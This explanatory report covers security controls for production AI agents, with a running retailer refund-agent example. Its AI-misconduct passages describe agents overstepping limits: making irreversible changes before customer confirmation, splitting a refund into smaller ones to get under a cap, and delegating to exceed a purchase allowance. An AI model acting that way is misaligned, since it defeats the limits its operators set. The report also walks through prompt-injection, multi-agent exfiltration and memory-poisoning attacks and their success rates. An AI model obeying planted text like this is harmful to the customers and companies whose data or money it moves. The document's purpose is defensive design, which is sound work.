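# Default context, access and audit controls for production AI agents

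## What a production AI agent is and where its controls sit

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a goal by operating other software. It looks up a record, reads the result, works out a next step, and perhaps sends an email or moves money. A production agent does this on live systems and real data, as part of a company's ordinary work. The US government's definition, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), has two parts: one or more generative AI models, and the "scaffolding software" through which a model can use tools and take actions. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.)

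Companies can control a production AI agent through three layers of the software around the model. The context layer selects, labels and limits the information that reaches the model. The access layer establishes the agent's identity and determines which of its requests to other software may run. The audit layer records what the agent received and did, for whom and under which rule.

### The agent loop

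A language model takes in text and produces text. *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that the model cannot run code or overwrite a file. The AWS customer's own application reads the model's output and decides whether to act on it.

An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. Other agents follow the same pattern:

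1. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to run one of the tools with particular arguments.
3. If the model has requested a tool, the program runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a final answer comes.

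The request in step 2 is a tool call, and the context is everything in the prompt at a given moment. Codex resends the whole conversation, including tool results, on each round. A line from a database or a web page is therefore in the same prompt as the company's own instructions, which is important for security. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the user sees an answer, so a person who reads only the final message sees very little of what happened.

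### One refund request, three control points

David Richardson, the vice-president in charge of AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, gave VentureBeat a simple example. A customer-service agent can grant refunds of up to $100 but must pass larger ones to a human.

Suppose this agent works for an online retailer and has three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds, and one hands the conversation to staff. A customer signs in, writes that the headphones she ordered arrived broken, and asks for her $80 back.

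The program first assembles the context from the retailer's instructions, the tool descriptions, her account number and her message. This is the first control point, where somebody has to decide whether to include her full card number and whether to label her message as text from outside the company.

The model then returns a request to look up the order. Before the program runs it, the access layer can check that the order belongs to the customer who signed in. This is the second control point, and it applies again when the model requests an $80 refund to the original card. If the headphones cost $140 instead, the refund call should fail here and the conversation should go to a person. The order record enters the context between the two calls, so the first control point also applies again, as it does for every tool result.

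The third control point is the record, which has to cover the whole task. Without it, the retailer's payment system would show that $80 left the account, but not what text the model had been given when it requested the refund, on whose behalf it acted, or which rule allowed the call. Engineers call the linked record of all the steps in one task a trace.

### The security terms, applied to the refund agent

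Most of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. Companies and researchers who answered NIST's questions about agent security widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

A principal is a person, program or agent that can hold permissions. The customer is one principal and the refund agent is another. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, as when the customer signs in. Authorization determines what that principal may do. For example, the customer may see only her own orders.

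Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorized to do. For example, an agent may have a refund tool, but whether it may send a given amount to a given card is a separate decision for each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three restrict which tools the model can reach, but as shipped, none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's normal code path accepted a well-formed request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about what Stripe's own servers might do.

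Two principles govern how an organisation grants permissions. Least privilege means that a principal gets only the permissions its current task needs, so the refund agent can refund an order but cannot edit the customer's bank details. Deny by default means that the access layer refuses every call that no rule explicitly allows. If a developer connects a new tool that issues gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use it.

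The refund agent probably reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the number at the start of the year, though downloads don't measure how many agents are working. MCP gives the retailer a standard way to connect its order database, but it does not require anyone to check who is making a request, because the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional.

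Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, a fraudster might type into the "reason for return" box that a manager has already approved a refund to a different card. Customers can use the box to report facts, such as that the item arrived broken, but they aren't authorized to use it to change where the money goes. The model can't determine that from the text alone.

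A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that somebody leads into using them for a person who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact condition. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource at a user's request although

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R.$$

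If the refund agent's database account can read every order and a customer asks to see her neighbour's, both parts of the condition are met and the agent should refuse. An ordinary question like this can expose the order even if nobody has planted hidden text.

### Where the harm comes from

If an agent makes a payment it should not have made, an outsider may have planted an instruction, the agent may have made a mistake on its own, or a person may have set the system up badly, and each cause needs a different remedy.

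Planted instructions get the most attention. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's own task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high-volume customer service, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, rates varied widely within each group, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the comparison.

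Agents also break rules when no one is attacking them. In the airline and retail customer-service tasks of *NOMOS* (2026), the most common violation by an agent without extra safeguards was making an irreversible change before the customer gave the confirmation that company policy required. Other failures look more like workarounds. For example, an agent that cannot refund $240 in one call might issue three refunds of $80, each within the limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case in which a task permits one purchase, the agent delegates it to two other agents with an allowance of one item each, and the company ends up with two items.

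People can also configure an agent badly, for example by typing 1,000 where the limit should be 100, or by connecting the agent with the finance department's credentials to save time. The six cyber agencies give the example of a support system in which an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, grants it broad access at start-up, and lets the system reuse that decision instead of checking each request. This configuration allows an attacker who compromises the component to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

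A check on each call handles the first two sources without having to detect which one is responsible. It blocks a $5,000 refund whether a fraudster's text or the model's own error produced the request. It does not protect against a bad configuration, because it will apply a mistyped limit as written. No check on amounts will catch an $80 refund for headphones that were not broken.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

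The retailer could write "never refund more than $100" into the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes customer-facing agents whose entire company policy, a rulebook of many pages, is only in the system prompt.

Model providers rank the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, Bolin explains, each item has a role, and system text carries more weight than a user's message. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such ranking imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The $100 instruction therefore makes a compliant output more likely but does not guarantee it. By contrast, when a line of code compares the amount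 with 100 and refuses the call, no text in the context can alter the result of the comparison.

Putting a policy in the prompt greatly reduces violations but doesn't prevent them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke violations. The model made forbidden calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. That improvement is reason enough for a retailer to include the rule in the prompt, but not to rely on it as a limit. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, with rates for individual models ranging from 25% to 85%. Missing information was part of the cause. If the retailer bars refunds to accounts under fraud review, and the fraud flag is in a system the agent never reads, even a model that always follows its prompt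 will break the rule.

Where a rule appears also affects whether agents follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents the same rule in the same environment, either stated by the user or written in a document. In runs without the benchmark's added persistence condition, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when the user stated it and in 64.9% when it was in a document. All twelve models broke the rule more often when it was in a document, though the gap was at most about five percentage points for the six most reliable. Better models reduce the problem, but an agent is still more likely to break a refund limit it looks up in a staff handbook than one in its instructions.

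AWS seems right to insist on checking calls outside the model, though its insistence deserves some suspicion because it sells a product that does this. David C, who has no such product to sell, also calls for deterministic safeguards, which give the same answer to the same request every time. Moving the check outside the model is not enough if the check is another language model. The off-the-shelf model guards in *AgentPolicyForge* still let through roughly 10% to 17% of the attacks. A deterministic check also doesn't help with calls that go around it. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, but tools that arrive through MCP have to enforce their own restrictions. Similarly, an agent could get around a $100 limit on the refund tool if it also has a password to the payment system.

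Some rules cannot be written as a comparison. "Be generous with customers who have waited a long time" has to stay in the prompt, and the retailer has to accept that the model will apply it unevenly.

### Three meanings of "default"

Vendors and standards bodies often describe protections as defaults, and the word covers three quite different situations.

Some controls are available but optional. To enforce the $100 rule with AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the customer must create a policy engine and write the policies. A retailer that doesn't do this has no limit outside the prompt. Authorization in MCP is also optional.

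A control may instead be on for every new customer until someone turns it off, which is the ordinary meaning of a default control. Tracing is on by default in this sense if the platform records a trace of the first refund without anyone at the retailer asking for it. Someone can still turn tracing off later, and AWS lists disabled logging among the suspicious signs that its threat-detection service looks for.

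A customer may also be unable to switch a control off. In Cedar, the language AgentCore customers use to write policies, a rule that forbids a call always overrides a rule that permits it. The retailer can rewrite or delete its rules, but it cannot change that order. This kind of protection still holds if an administrator is careless, but it gives the customer less flexibility.

"Deny by default" can also mislead, because "default" here describes how a check treats a call that no rule mentions, not whether the check is running. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway between an agent and its tools "blocks everything by default" only after the customer has attached a policy to it.

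## The context layer: what information an agent is given

The refund agent can apply the retailer's rules only if it has the facts they depend on, such as what the customer bought, when it arrived and what the retailer counts as a return. *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents* (Kelly, 2026) defines business context as the rules, definitions and operational knowledge that agents rely on. Companies keep it in databases, documents and the memories of experienced staff. The context layer must give the model the relevant part and withhold anything the user isn't allowed to see.

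### From a database to the prompt

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI agent whether she can still return headphones she bought in October. The answer depends on her order, the returns policy and perhaps an earlier conversation with support. The retailer's developers have to connect the agent to all three sources. They often also build a search index, which holds copies of the text.

An agent that is connected to a data source also needs to know what the data means. An order table may have a column named "dlv_dt", but nothing in the table shows that this is the delivery date, or that the 30-day return period starts then and not on the day of purchase. Somebody has to map business terms to columns and record how the tables relate. The AWS tutorial *Build a semantic ontology to power AI assistants on AWS* describes one method, in which developers store the relationships as a graph (a network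 of points and links), add an index that finds entries by meaning, and let an automated layer add facts that it learns from use.

Retrieval then selects the few records and passages that seem relevant to the question. Each should carry a label giving its source, its date, who may read it and whether an outsider could have written it. The software can write this label into the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks or encodes untrusted text to signal its origin to the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences of this kind generally rely on learned model behaviour and give no hard guarantee. The software can also keep the label in its own records, where a later check can read it and nothing in the prompt can change it.

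Freshness matters most for records that change during the day. If the index copied an order at 9 a.m. and an employee refunded it at noon, an agent that reads the copy at 2 p.m. may refund it again. A freshness check compares the copy's age with a limit for that type of data and rereads the source if the copy is too old. The limit might be a few seconds for a refund's status and a month for the returns policy.

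A model's context normally resets with each new interaction, so platforms offer separate memory functions that can return anything they store to the prompt weeks later. Amazon says the "episodic" function in AgentCore Memory lets agents apply past experiences to later interactions. AWS's *Knowledge graph*, a documentation page for the workplace assistant Amazon Quick, describes a graph of the people, projects and organisations in each user's files. Quick keeps this graph alongside facts and preferences from conversations.

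### Why the permission filter comes before the model

Everything in the context can affect what the model writes, and nothing inside the model checks whether the reader is allowed to see a given fact. If the software retrieves a neighbour's order and the prompt tells the model not to mention it, the retailer is again relying on an instruction. Checking the finished answer is also a weak safeguard, because the check would have to recognise the neighbour's order in a paraphrase such as "someone on your street had the same problem". By then, the agent may also have already put the details into a tool call, such as a search on an outside website.

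The access filter works best inside the search. Suppose the software ranks all support conversations by relevance, takes the top ten and then removes those the customer isn't allowed to see. If all ten belong to other people, she gets nothing, even if her own conversation ranked eleventh. Searching only the records she is allowed to read would put her conversation first.

Permissions can change while an agent works. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compares three times at which a system can check them:

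- When the task starts. This is simple, but the agent may go on reading data that somebody has since restricted.
- At each retrieval. Tallam calls this correct, though a task may fail halfway.
- Before the result goes to the user. This prevents unauthorized delivery, but it can waste the work already done.

Tallam, who works for the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, concludes that a system must check permissions at every retrieval, whatever else it does. But if a search index copied each document's permission list along with its text, even a check at every retrieval can be out of date, because the copy doesn't include permission changes made since.

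A filter also has to fail safely. Tallam describes a production platform that was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the software failed to tie a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a global setting, and later requests reached data outside the workspace without any attacker being involved. A related interface reported success even though the same step had failed. The engineers fixed the fallback by making the request fail instead.

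Filtering can make an answer misleading, too. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation, and the most important memo is in a restricted workspace. The agent may give the analyst a partial summary but should not present it as complete. Deciding how much to say about the gap is harder, because saying "I could not read the memo on contingent liabilities" reveals that the memo exists. A general notice that some sources were unavailable is probably the best default.

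### AWS Context, step by step

AWS Context is a service that builds and maintains a map of a company's data for its agents. AWS announced it in June 2026. By December it was generally available, with free creation and storage of the graph for supported AWS data services, as Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*, reports. AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale* (2026) sets out the design. For the retailer it would work roughly like this:

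1. The service examines the retailer's tables and documents and infers relationships, for example that a number in the refunds table refers to a row in the orders table.
2. Data stewards, the employees responsible for the quality of a data set, review these inferences, promote the good ones to production and attach definitions and usage rules.
3. An agent searches the graph through a programming interface or MCP.
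4. The query inherits the permissions of the user for whom the agent acts, so the agent can see and follow only the relationships open to that user.
5. The result comes with a link to its source.

Applying permissions to relationships as well as documents is a good decision, because a link between a named employee and a disciplinary case reveals something even to a person who cannot open the case file. In TechTarget's *AWS latest to introduce context layer for agentic AI*, Donald Farmer of the consultancy TreeHive Strategy called the identity-aware query design the best idea in the June announcement. Lagonsin's example of source tracing is an AI agent that assesses a water-damage insurance claim and cites the exact policy clause. A citation lets somebody check the answer, but it does not prove that the clause supports it.

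Farmer was less happy with how the graph learns. According to AWS, the graph tracks which sources produce correct results and which join paths (ways of linking tables) agents rely on, then shares what it learns with other agents without further human curation. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) still describes the service as improving as agents and experts use it. Farmer objected that this assumes the agents are right. Suppose one agent links refunds to customers by email address, and so treats family members who share an address as one person. If other agents adopt the same join path, the error spreads, and the path's popularity counts as evidence for it. Stewards review the relationships that the service infers, but according to AWS, what the graph learns from use can spread without review.

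Jake Dolezal of McKnight Consulting Group told TechTarget in June that everything in AWS's announcement centered on data lakes, warehouses and static objects, while agents increasingly need live operational data. The December offer partly addresses this by including Aurora and DynamoDB, databases that companies use for live transactions. Lagonsin does not report how quickly changes in those databases reach the graph.

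Several parts of the product are still in preview, including support for customers' own formal definitions of business terms and for data catalogues from Snowflake and Databricks. A version that maps software code has been announced for early 2027.

### What the accuracy figures can support

All the published results come from AWS or its early customers, and Lagonsin's report gives no sample sizes or test designs. AWS says its internal graph has more than 9 million nodes, covers more than a million dashboards and datasets, and handles millions of queries a day. These numbers are good evidence that the system runs at scale, but they don't measure whether its answers are right.

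AWS also reports that in one internal test the graph helped agents find the right dashboard 40% more often. If that is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 84%, and only the second would make an assistant dependable. The manufacturer 3M reports that accuracy on "top questions" doubled in a preview, but the starting accuracy is again unclear. Staff had also probably defined those questions more carefully than others.

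The Spanish bank BBVA tested AWS Context on loan processing, where the rules about default risk are spread across several systems and a small group of specialists. Gregorio Blanco, its head of data for AI, says that 54% of answers were right when agents had only raw data, 89% in early testing with AWS Context, and up to 97% after corrections.

The fall from 46 to 11 is large but plausible, because an agent can hardly apply the bank's definition of default if it has never seen it. But the comparison is with raw data alone, so BBVA might have achieved much of the gain by putting a document of its rules in the prompt. The last step, from 11 to 3, is harder to interpret. If the bank corrected some answers and then asked the same questions again, the 97% partly measures whether the system stored the corrections.

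A controlled test would give the same model the same questions under three conditions: raw data, raw data with a written rulebook, and AWS Context. The bank would draw the questions from real work before the test began, and graders would not know which condition produced each answer. Staff would make corrections on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another. Blanco says the agent now asks when a term is undefined. Because a system can avoid errors by asking often, the test would also have to count requests for clarification separately.

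A score of 97 correct answers out of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 8%. With the same percentage correct on 1,000 questions, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4%. AWS and its customers don't report testing whether the permission filter holds when someone tries to get around it.

### Documents and memories that carry instructions

Richer context also gives attackers more places to insert instructions. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, treat prompt injection as an authorization problem. If a document includes the words "also copy Bob" and the agent obeys them, it is treating data as though it had authority. They argue that the software must separate facts that help with a decision from text meant to dictate it, before either reaches the model.

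Some new context products also give agents instructions. In June AWS previewed "skill assets", which link a data set to files in places such as code repositories and wikis, so that agents can retrieve both context and instructions for using the data. This is a sensible way to tell an agent which filters to apply to a sales table, but anyone who can edit a linked wiki page may be able to put their own instructions where the agent expects to find them. A company that uses such files should control who edits them as strictly as it controls who edits the system prompt.

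Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later tasks. Suppose a fraudster tells the refund agent in March that a manager has approved refunds to any card for his account. The agent refuses his request that day but saves a summary of the conversation that includes "manager approved refunds to other cards" and omits that the claim came from him. When he asks again in May, the software retrieves that sentence and gives it to the agent as an established fact.

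An attack through memory is harder to notice than one through a document because weeks may separate the planted text from the bad payment. Somebody who inspects only the May conversation will find no injection. Keeping a separate memory for each user limits the damage to the fraudster's own account, but a memory that all agents share has no such limit, which is another reason to be careful about a graph that learns from use.

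### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

A permission filter judges one item at a time, and sometimes the secret is in the combination. Suppose a manager may see average salaries for teams but not individual salaries. She asks an agent for the average in a team of five, which is $50,000. One person leaves, and she asks again about the remaining four, whose average is $47,000. The agent may answer both questions, and the salary of the person who left follows from simple arithmetic:

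$$5 \times 50{,}000 - 4 \times 47{,}000 = 62{,}000.$$

Designers of statistical databases have known for decades about this problem, which Tallam calls aggregation inference. Tallam explains that agents make it worse because they find and combine sources during the task. Nobody may know in advance which sources they will combine, and the user may not know afterwards which ones contributed to the result. Tallam cites Li (2026), in which agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people by splitting the job into harmless-looking searches.

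Tallam also cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each acceptable but together break a company's policy. It succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 enterprise scenarios. Combining identifying details was only one of the attack's four methods, so the 71% is not a rate for this kind of leak alone.

No general solution exists for leaks caused by combining information. A company can forbid particular combinations, such as two averages for overlapping groups, and record which sources contributed to each answer. Tallam points to PCAS, which tracks how each message and tool result depends on earlier ones and raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. That result covers policies in general, so it doesn't show how many of these leaks PCAS would catch.

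### Restrictions that travel with the data

A permission filter decides whether a document may enter the context. Information-flow control also governs where its content may go afterwards. The software attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to everything that it makes from that data. If each value $x$ has a set of permitted readers, a new value made from $a$ and $b$ gets only the readers they have in common:

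$$\text{readers}(f(a,b)) = \text{readers}(a) \cap \text{readers}(b).$$

A tool call may then send $x$ to a recipient only if the recipient is in $\text{readers}(x)$. Suppose the customer and the support team may read an order, while support and purchasing may read a supplier's memo about faulty headphones. Only support may read a summary of the two, so the software blocks emailing that summary to the customer, however the model worded it. A similar label records whether data is trusted, and anything made from untrusted text is also untrusted. These labels do not solve the salary problem, because the manager may read both averages and so may also read anything derived from them.

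A language model's output is hard to label because any part of the context may have affected it. The only safe label is the strictest combination of the labels on all the inputs. Once an agent has read one outside email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would block most of its useful work.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks an agent to summarise the week's return reasons and email the summary to Dana in purchasing. One customer has written in the reason box that the summary should also go to an outside address. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would proceed as follows:

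1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program in restricted Python: fetch the reasons, summarise them, email Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the return reasons in a variable with a tag that records their origin and restrictions.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the reasons and returns a summary. The interpreter stores this with a tag as well.
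4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies the company's policies to the tagged data.

The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model. It may spoil the summary, but it cannot make the program send a second email, because the privileged model wrote the program without that sentence in its context.

Keeping the planner from reading the data makes an agent somewhat less useful, because the planner cannot adapt its plan to what the data contains. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data for office-style tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

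Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database and another sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. Both the database agent and the coordinator correctly handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the applicants' data to the outside address.

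Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately is still not enough, because the Slack attack got through that arrangement and an attacker who knows the system can target that weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss tends to shrink with more capable models and is modest for the strongest. They ran their agents without any data policies, so these results concern only whether planted text can change which tools an agent calls.

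*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can also miss information revealed when a program doesn't take a branch. If a program changes a public value only when a secret is true, an unchanged value reveals that the secret is false, yet it carries no secret label. The leak is one bit, which most information-flow systems allow. Another limit is that CaMeL evaluates its policies when a tool call comes up, not before the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans in advance.

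A more basic problem for the refund agent is that CaMeL trusts the user's request. That is reasonable when the user is an employee, but here the user may be the fraudster. The retailer would have to write the plan itself and treat the customer's message as data, which gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

### What the context layer should do by default

Permission filtering should be on for every retrieval from the moment a developer connects a source. The software should use the current permissions of the person the agent acts for, and return nothing if it cannot determine them. AWS Context's inherited permissions are close to this, and platforms have little reason to offer less.

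Labels for source, date and trust should also be automatic, and the platform should keep them outside the prompt. The labels need to stay attached when an agent summarises a text, saves it to memory or passes it to another agent, since the fraudster's March conversation and the Slack attack both worked because the label was lost at such a step. Memory should be separate for each user unless a person approves a shared entry. The agent's software should read the live record again before a payment or another change that is hard to reverse.

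Vendors can't supply sensible defaults for combinations of facts, because only the company knows which of its facts are dangerous together. A CaMeL-style split seems worth making standard for employees' agents that read outside text and can also send private data out of the company. A planted instruction can do the most damage through those agents, and the company can usually trust requests from the employees who use them.

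## Agent identity and permissions borrowed from a user

The access layer has to identify both the person and the agent before it can decide anything about a tool call. It needs the person's identity to apply their permissions to a search, and it needs the agent's identity because two agents that work for the same person may have different jobs.

### Finding and registering agents

A company cannot give an identity to an agent it doesn't know about. The retailer's security team may know about the refund agent but not that the marketing department runs its own agent, with a database password that someone copied from an older program. Coding assistants are harder to track because they run on developers' laptops. According to AWS, developers often let these assistants use credentials meant for a person, including administrator credentials.

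As an easy first step, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) recommends that AWS customers list every workload that calls a model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and record the role each workload uses. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. The list would include the marketing agent if it uses Bedrock, but not a coding assistant that calls a model through another company's service. The retailer could also check what connects to the order database and the payment system, since an agent has to connect to them to do any damage there.

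Vendors have begun to sell tools that find agents. On December 1, 2026, AWS announced that Continuum, its autonomous security service, can discover agents running in a customer's environment, though KBY Technologies found no price or date for general availability. *SailPoint Agent Identity Security for AI agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, by Fitch, Conti and colleagues, promotes a product that finds agents, assigns owners to them and lets staff review and revoke their access.

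A registry lists the agents that a company has approved, ideally with each agent's owner, purpose, tools and maximum permissions. AgentCore Identity, the part of AWS's agent platform that manages identities and credentials, includes a directory for this. Every agent in the directory has a unique identifier, whether it runs on AWS or elsewhere, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*. AWS also recommends a registry of approved MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents, because a compromised server can use an agent's credentials to copy data out of the company.

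A registry contains only what people enter, so somebody should regularly compare it with what discovery finds. An unregistered agent has no accountable owner. A registered agent that has stopped running may still have working credentials, which somebody should delete.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

The simplest arrangement is for several agents to share a service account, which is an account that belongs to software. If the retailer's account can read and refund every order, the refund agent can too, whoever is talking to it. Only the agent's own code then stops one customer from seeing another's orders, and a bug or a planted instruction can expose them all. Disabling the account stops every agent that uses it, so the security team may hesitate to do it in an emergency. The payment log shows the account's name beside each refund, but not which agent made it or for whom. AWS's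 *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists this arrangement among practices to avoid.

A company may instead let the agent use the user's own credentials. The agent then can't open a file that the user can't open, which is an improvement. But it can do everything she can do, including approving invoices when she has only asked for a summary of her email. Ending her sessions to stop the agent also locks her out. The log doesn't distinguish her actions from the agent's, because the agent is impersonating her. Arcjet's *AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization* says impersonation may be the only option with an older system, and recommends keeping it narrow and brief and having the service that issues the credentials record it.

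The best arrangement for most agents that serve users is a separate agent identity acting for a named user. Each request carries both identities, and the data service can reject it because of either one. The security team can stop the agent for everybody or stop it acting for one user, and the log can show that the refund agent acted for a particular customer. AWS also recommends an organisation-wide rule that prevents any agent from taking on a role meant for a human. The main drawback is that every service the agent calls has to support requests with two identities, and many older ones don't.

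Some agents have no user and act for the company, such as one that compiles a stock report every night. A dedicated service account works well for such an agent, provided that no other agent shares the account and a named employee is responsible for it.

### Token exchange, from sign-in to the data

The third arrangement usually depends on tokens. An access token is a piece of data, often cryptographically signed, that a service accepts as evidence of what its holder may do. OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets a user give a program a limited-access token instead of a password. An extension called RFC 8693 lets a program exchange one token for another that suits a particular service. In an on-behalf-of exchange, the new token lets an agent act for a user who has already signed in.

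AWS made this kind of exchange generally available in 14 regions on April 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). Developers previously had to manage a separate consent step for each service the agent used.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through an example in which sales and finance employees share one agent but must not see each other's records. When a sales employee asks about her department's deals, which are in the customer-management service Salesforce, the process is as follows:

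1. **Sign-in.** She signs in through Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, which issues a signed token that includes her department.
2. **Entry check.** The platform that hosts the agent checks the token's signature, expiry date, issuer and department. If any check fails, it rejects the request before the agent's code runs.
3. **The agent's own credential.** AgentCore Identity issues a "workload access token" tied to both the agent and the employee. It works only with AgentCore services, so nobody can use it at Salesforce.
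4. **The exchange.** The agent presents this token and asks for one that Salesforce will accept. AgentCore Identity fetches the application's secret from a protected store and sends the employee's identity to Salesforce. The agent never handles the secret, and it can't request a token for another employee because its own token is tied to this one.
5. **The scoped token.** Salesforce verifies the request, finds the matching employee account and returns a token limited to what she may see.
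6. **The check at the data.** The agent queries Salesforce with the new token. Salesforce applies its own sharing rules and returns only the records open to her.

The agent's query in step 6 has no filter for her department. It doesn't need one, because Salesforce would not return finance records even if a planted instruction made the agent request them.

The example covers two other data sources. For DynamoDB, a database, the agent exchanges the employee's signed identity token for credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to her department's part of the table. The agent's own role can't read the table at all. If an administrator forgets to grant the permission that attaches the department label to these credentials, AWS silently drops the label and the database denies access. This is safer than the workspace failure that Tallam described, where missing information gave a session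 more access.

The protection is weaker for document search. In Bedrock Knowledge Bases, the agent's code adds the department filter to each search, and AWS acknowledges that its permission system can't enforce that filter. An attacker who controls the agent's code could leave the filter out. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department. That seems worth the trouble for finance or personnel files, but it is impractical if every employee has different permissions.

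### Whose name is in the token

A token exchange request can contain a "subject token" for the person and an "actor token" for the program acting for them. AWS says the token its service obtains carries both identities, but the instructions for the Salesforce example set the actor token to "None". Salesforce can presumably still see which registered application made the request, but if several agents share that registration, its records may not show which agent was involved. A company that wants attribution can check this by making a test request and looking at what the receiving service logs.

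Products also differ in which token fields identify the user and the agent. Auth0's on-behalf-of tokens put the user in the subject field and the agent in a field called "act". A custom design for Cognito that AWS describes puts the agent in the subject field and the user in a field called "onBehalfOf". A data service that reads only the subject field would apply the user's permissions in the first design and the agent's in the second.

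*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for representing an agent acting for somebody, because existing standards provide the parts but no consistent way to do this. The document was an individual's draft with an expiry date of November 1, 2026, not an approved standard, although Auth0 has already adopted it. Until the industry agrees on a format, a company that connects products from different vendors has to check the mapping between their formats itself.

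Implementations also differ in where the exchange runs. In Okta's *secure an imported amazon bedrock agentcore agent*, the agent's own code performs the exchange and signs the request with a private key. In the Salesforce example, AgentCore Identity performs the exchange outside the agent's code, which seems safer because an attacker who takes over the agent finds no long-lived secret in it.

### What AWS has said about IAM for agents

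AWS customers already control access through roles and policies in IAM (identity and access management). AWS announced AWS IAM for agents at its re:Invent conference on December 1, 2026. KBY Technologies, citing Amazon's briefing and the news site IT Pro's coverage of the keynote, reports that every agent and sub-agent will receive a verifiable identity with its own credentials. The stated principle is that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Neha Rungta, director of applied science in AWS Identity, said at the conference that an agent should pick its plan, "but definitely not its permissions".

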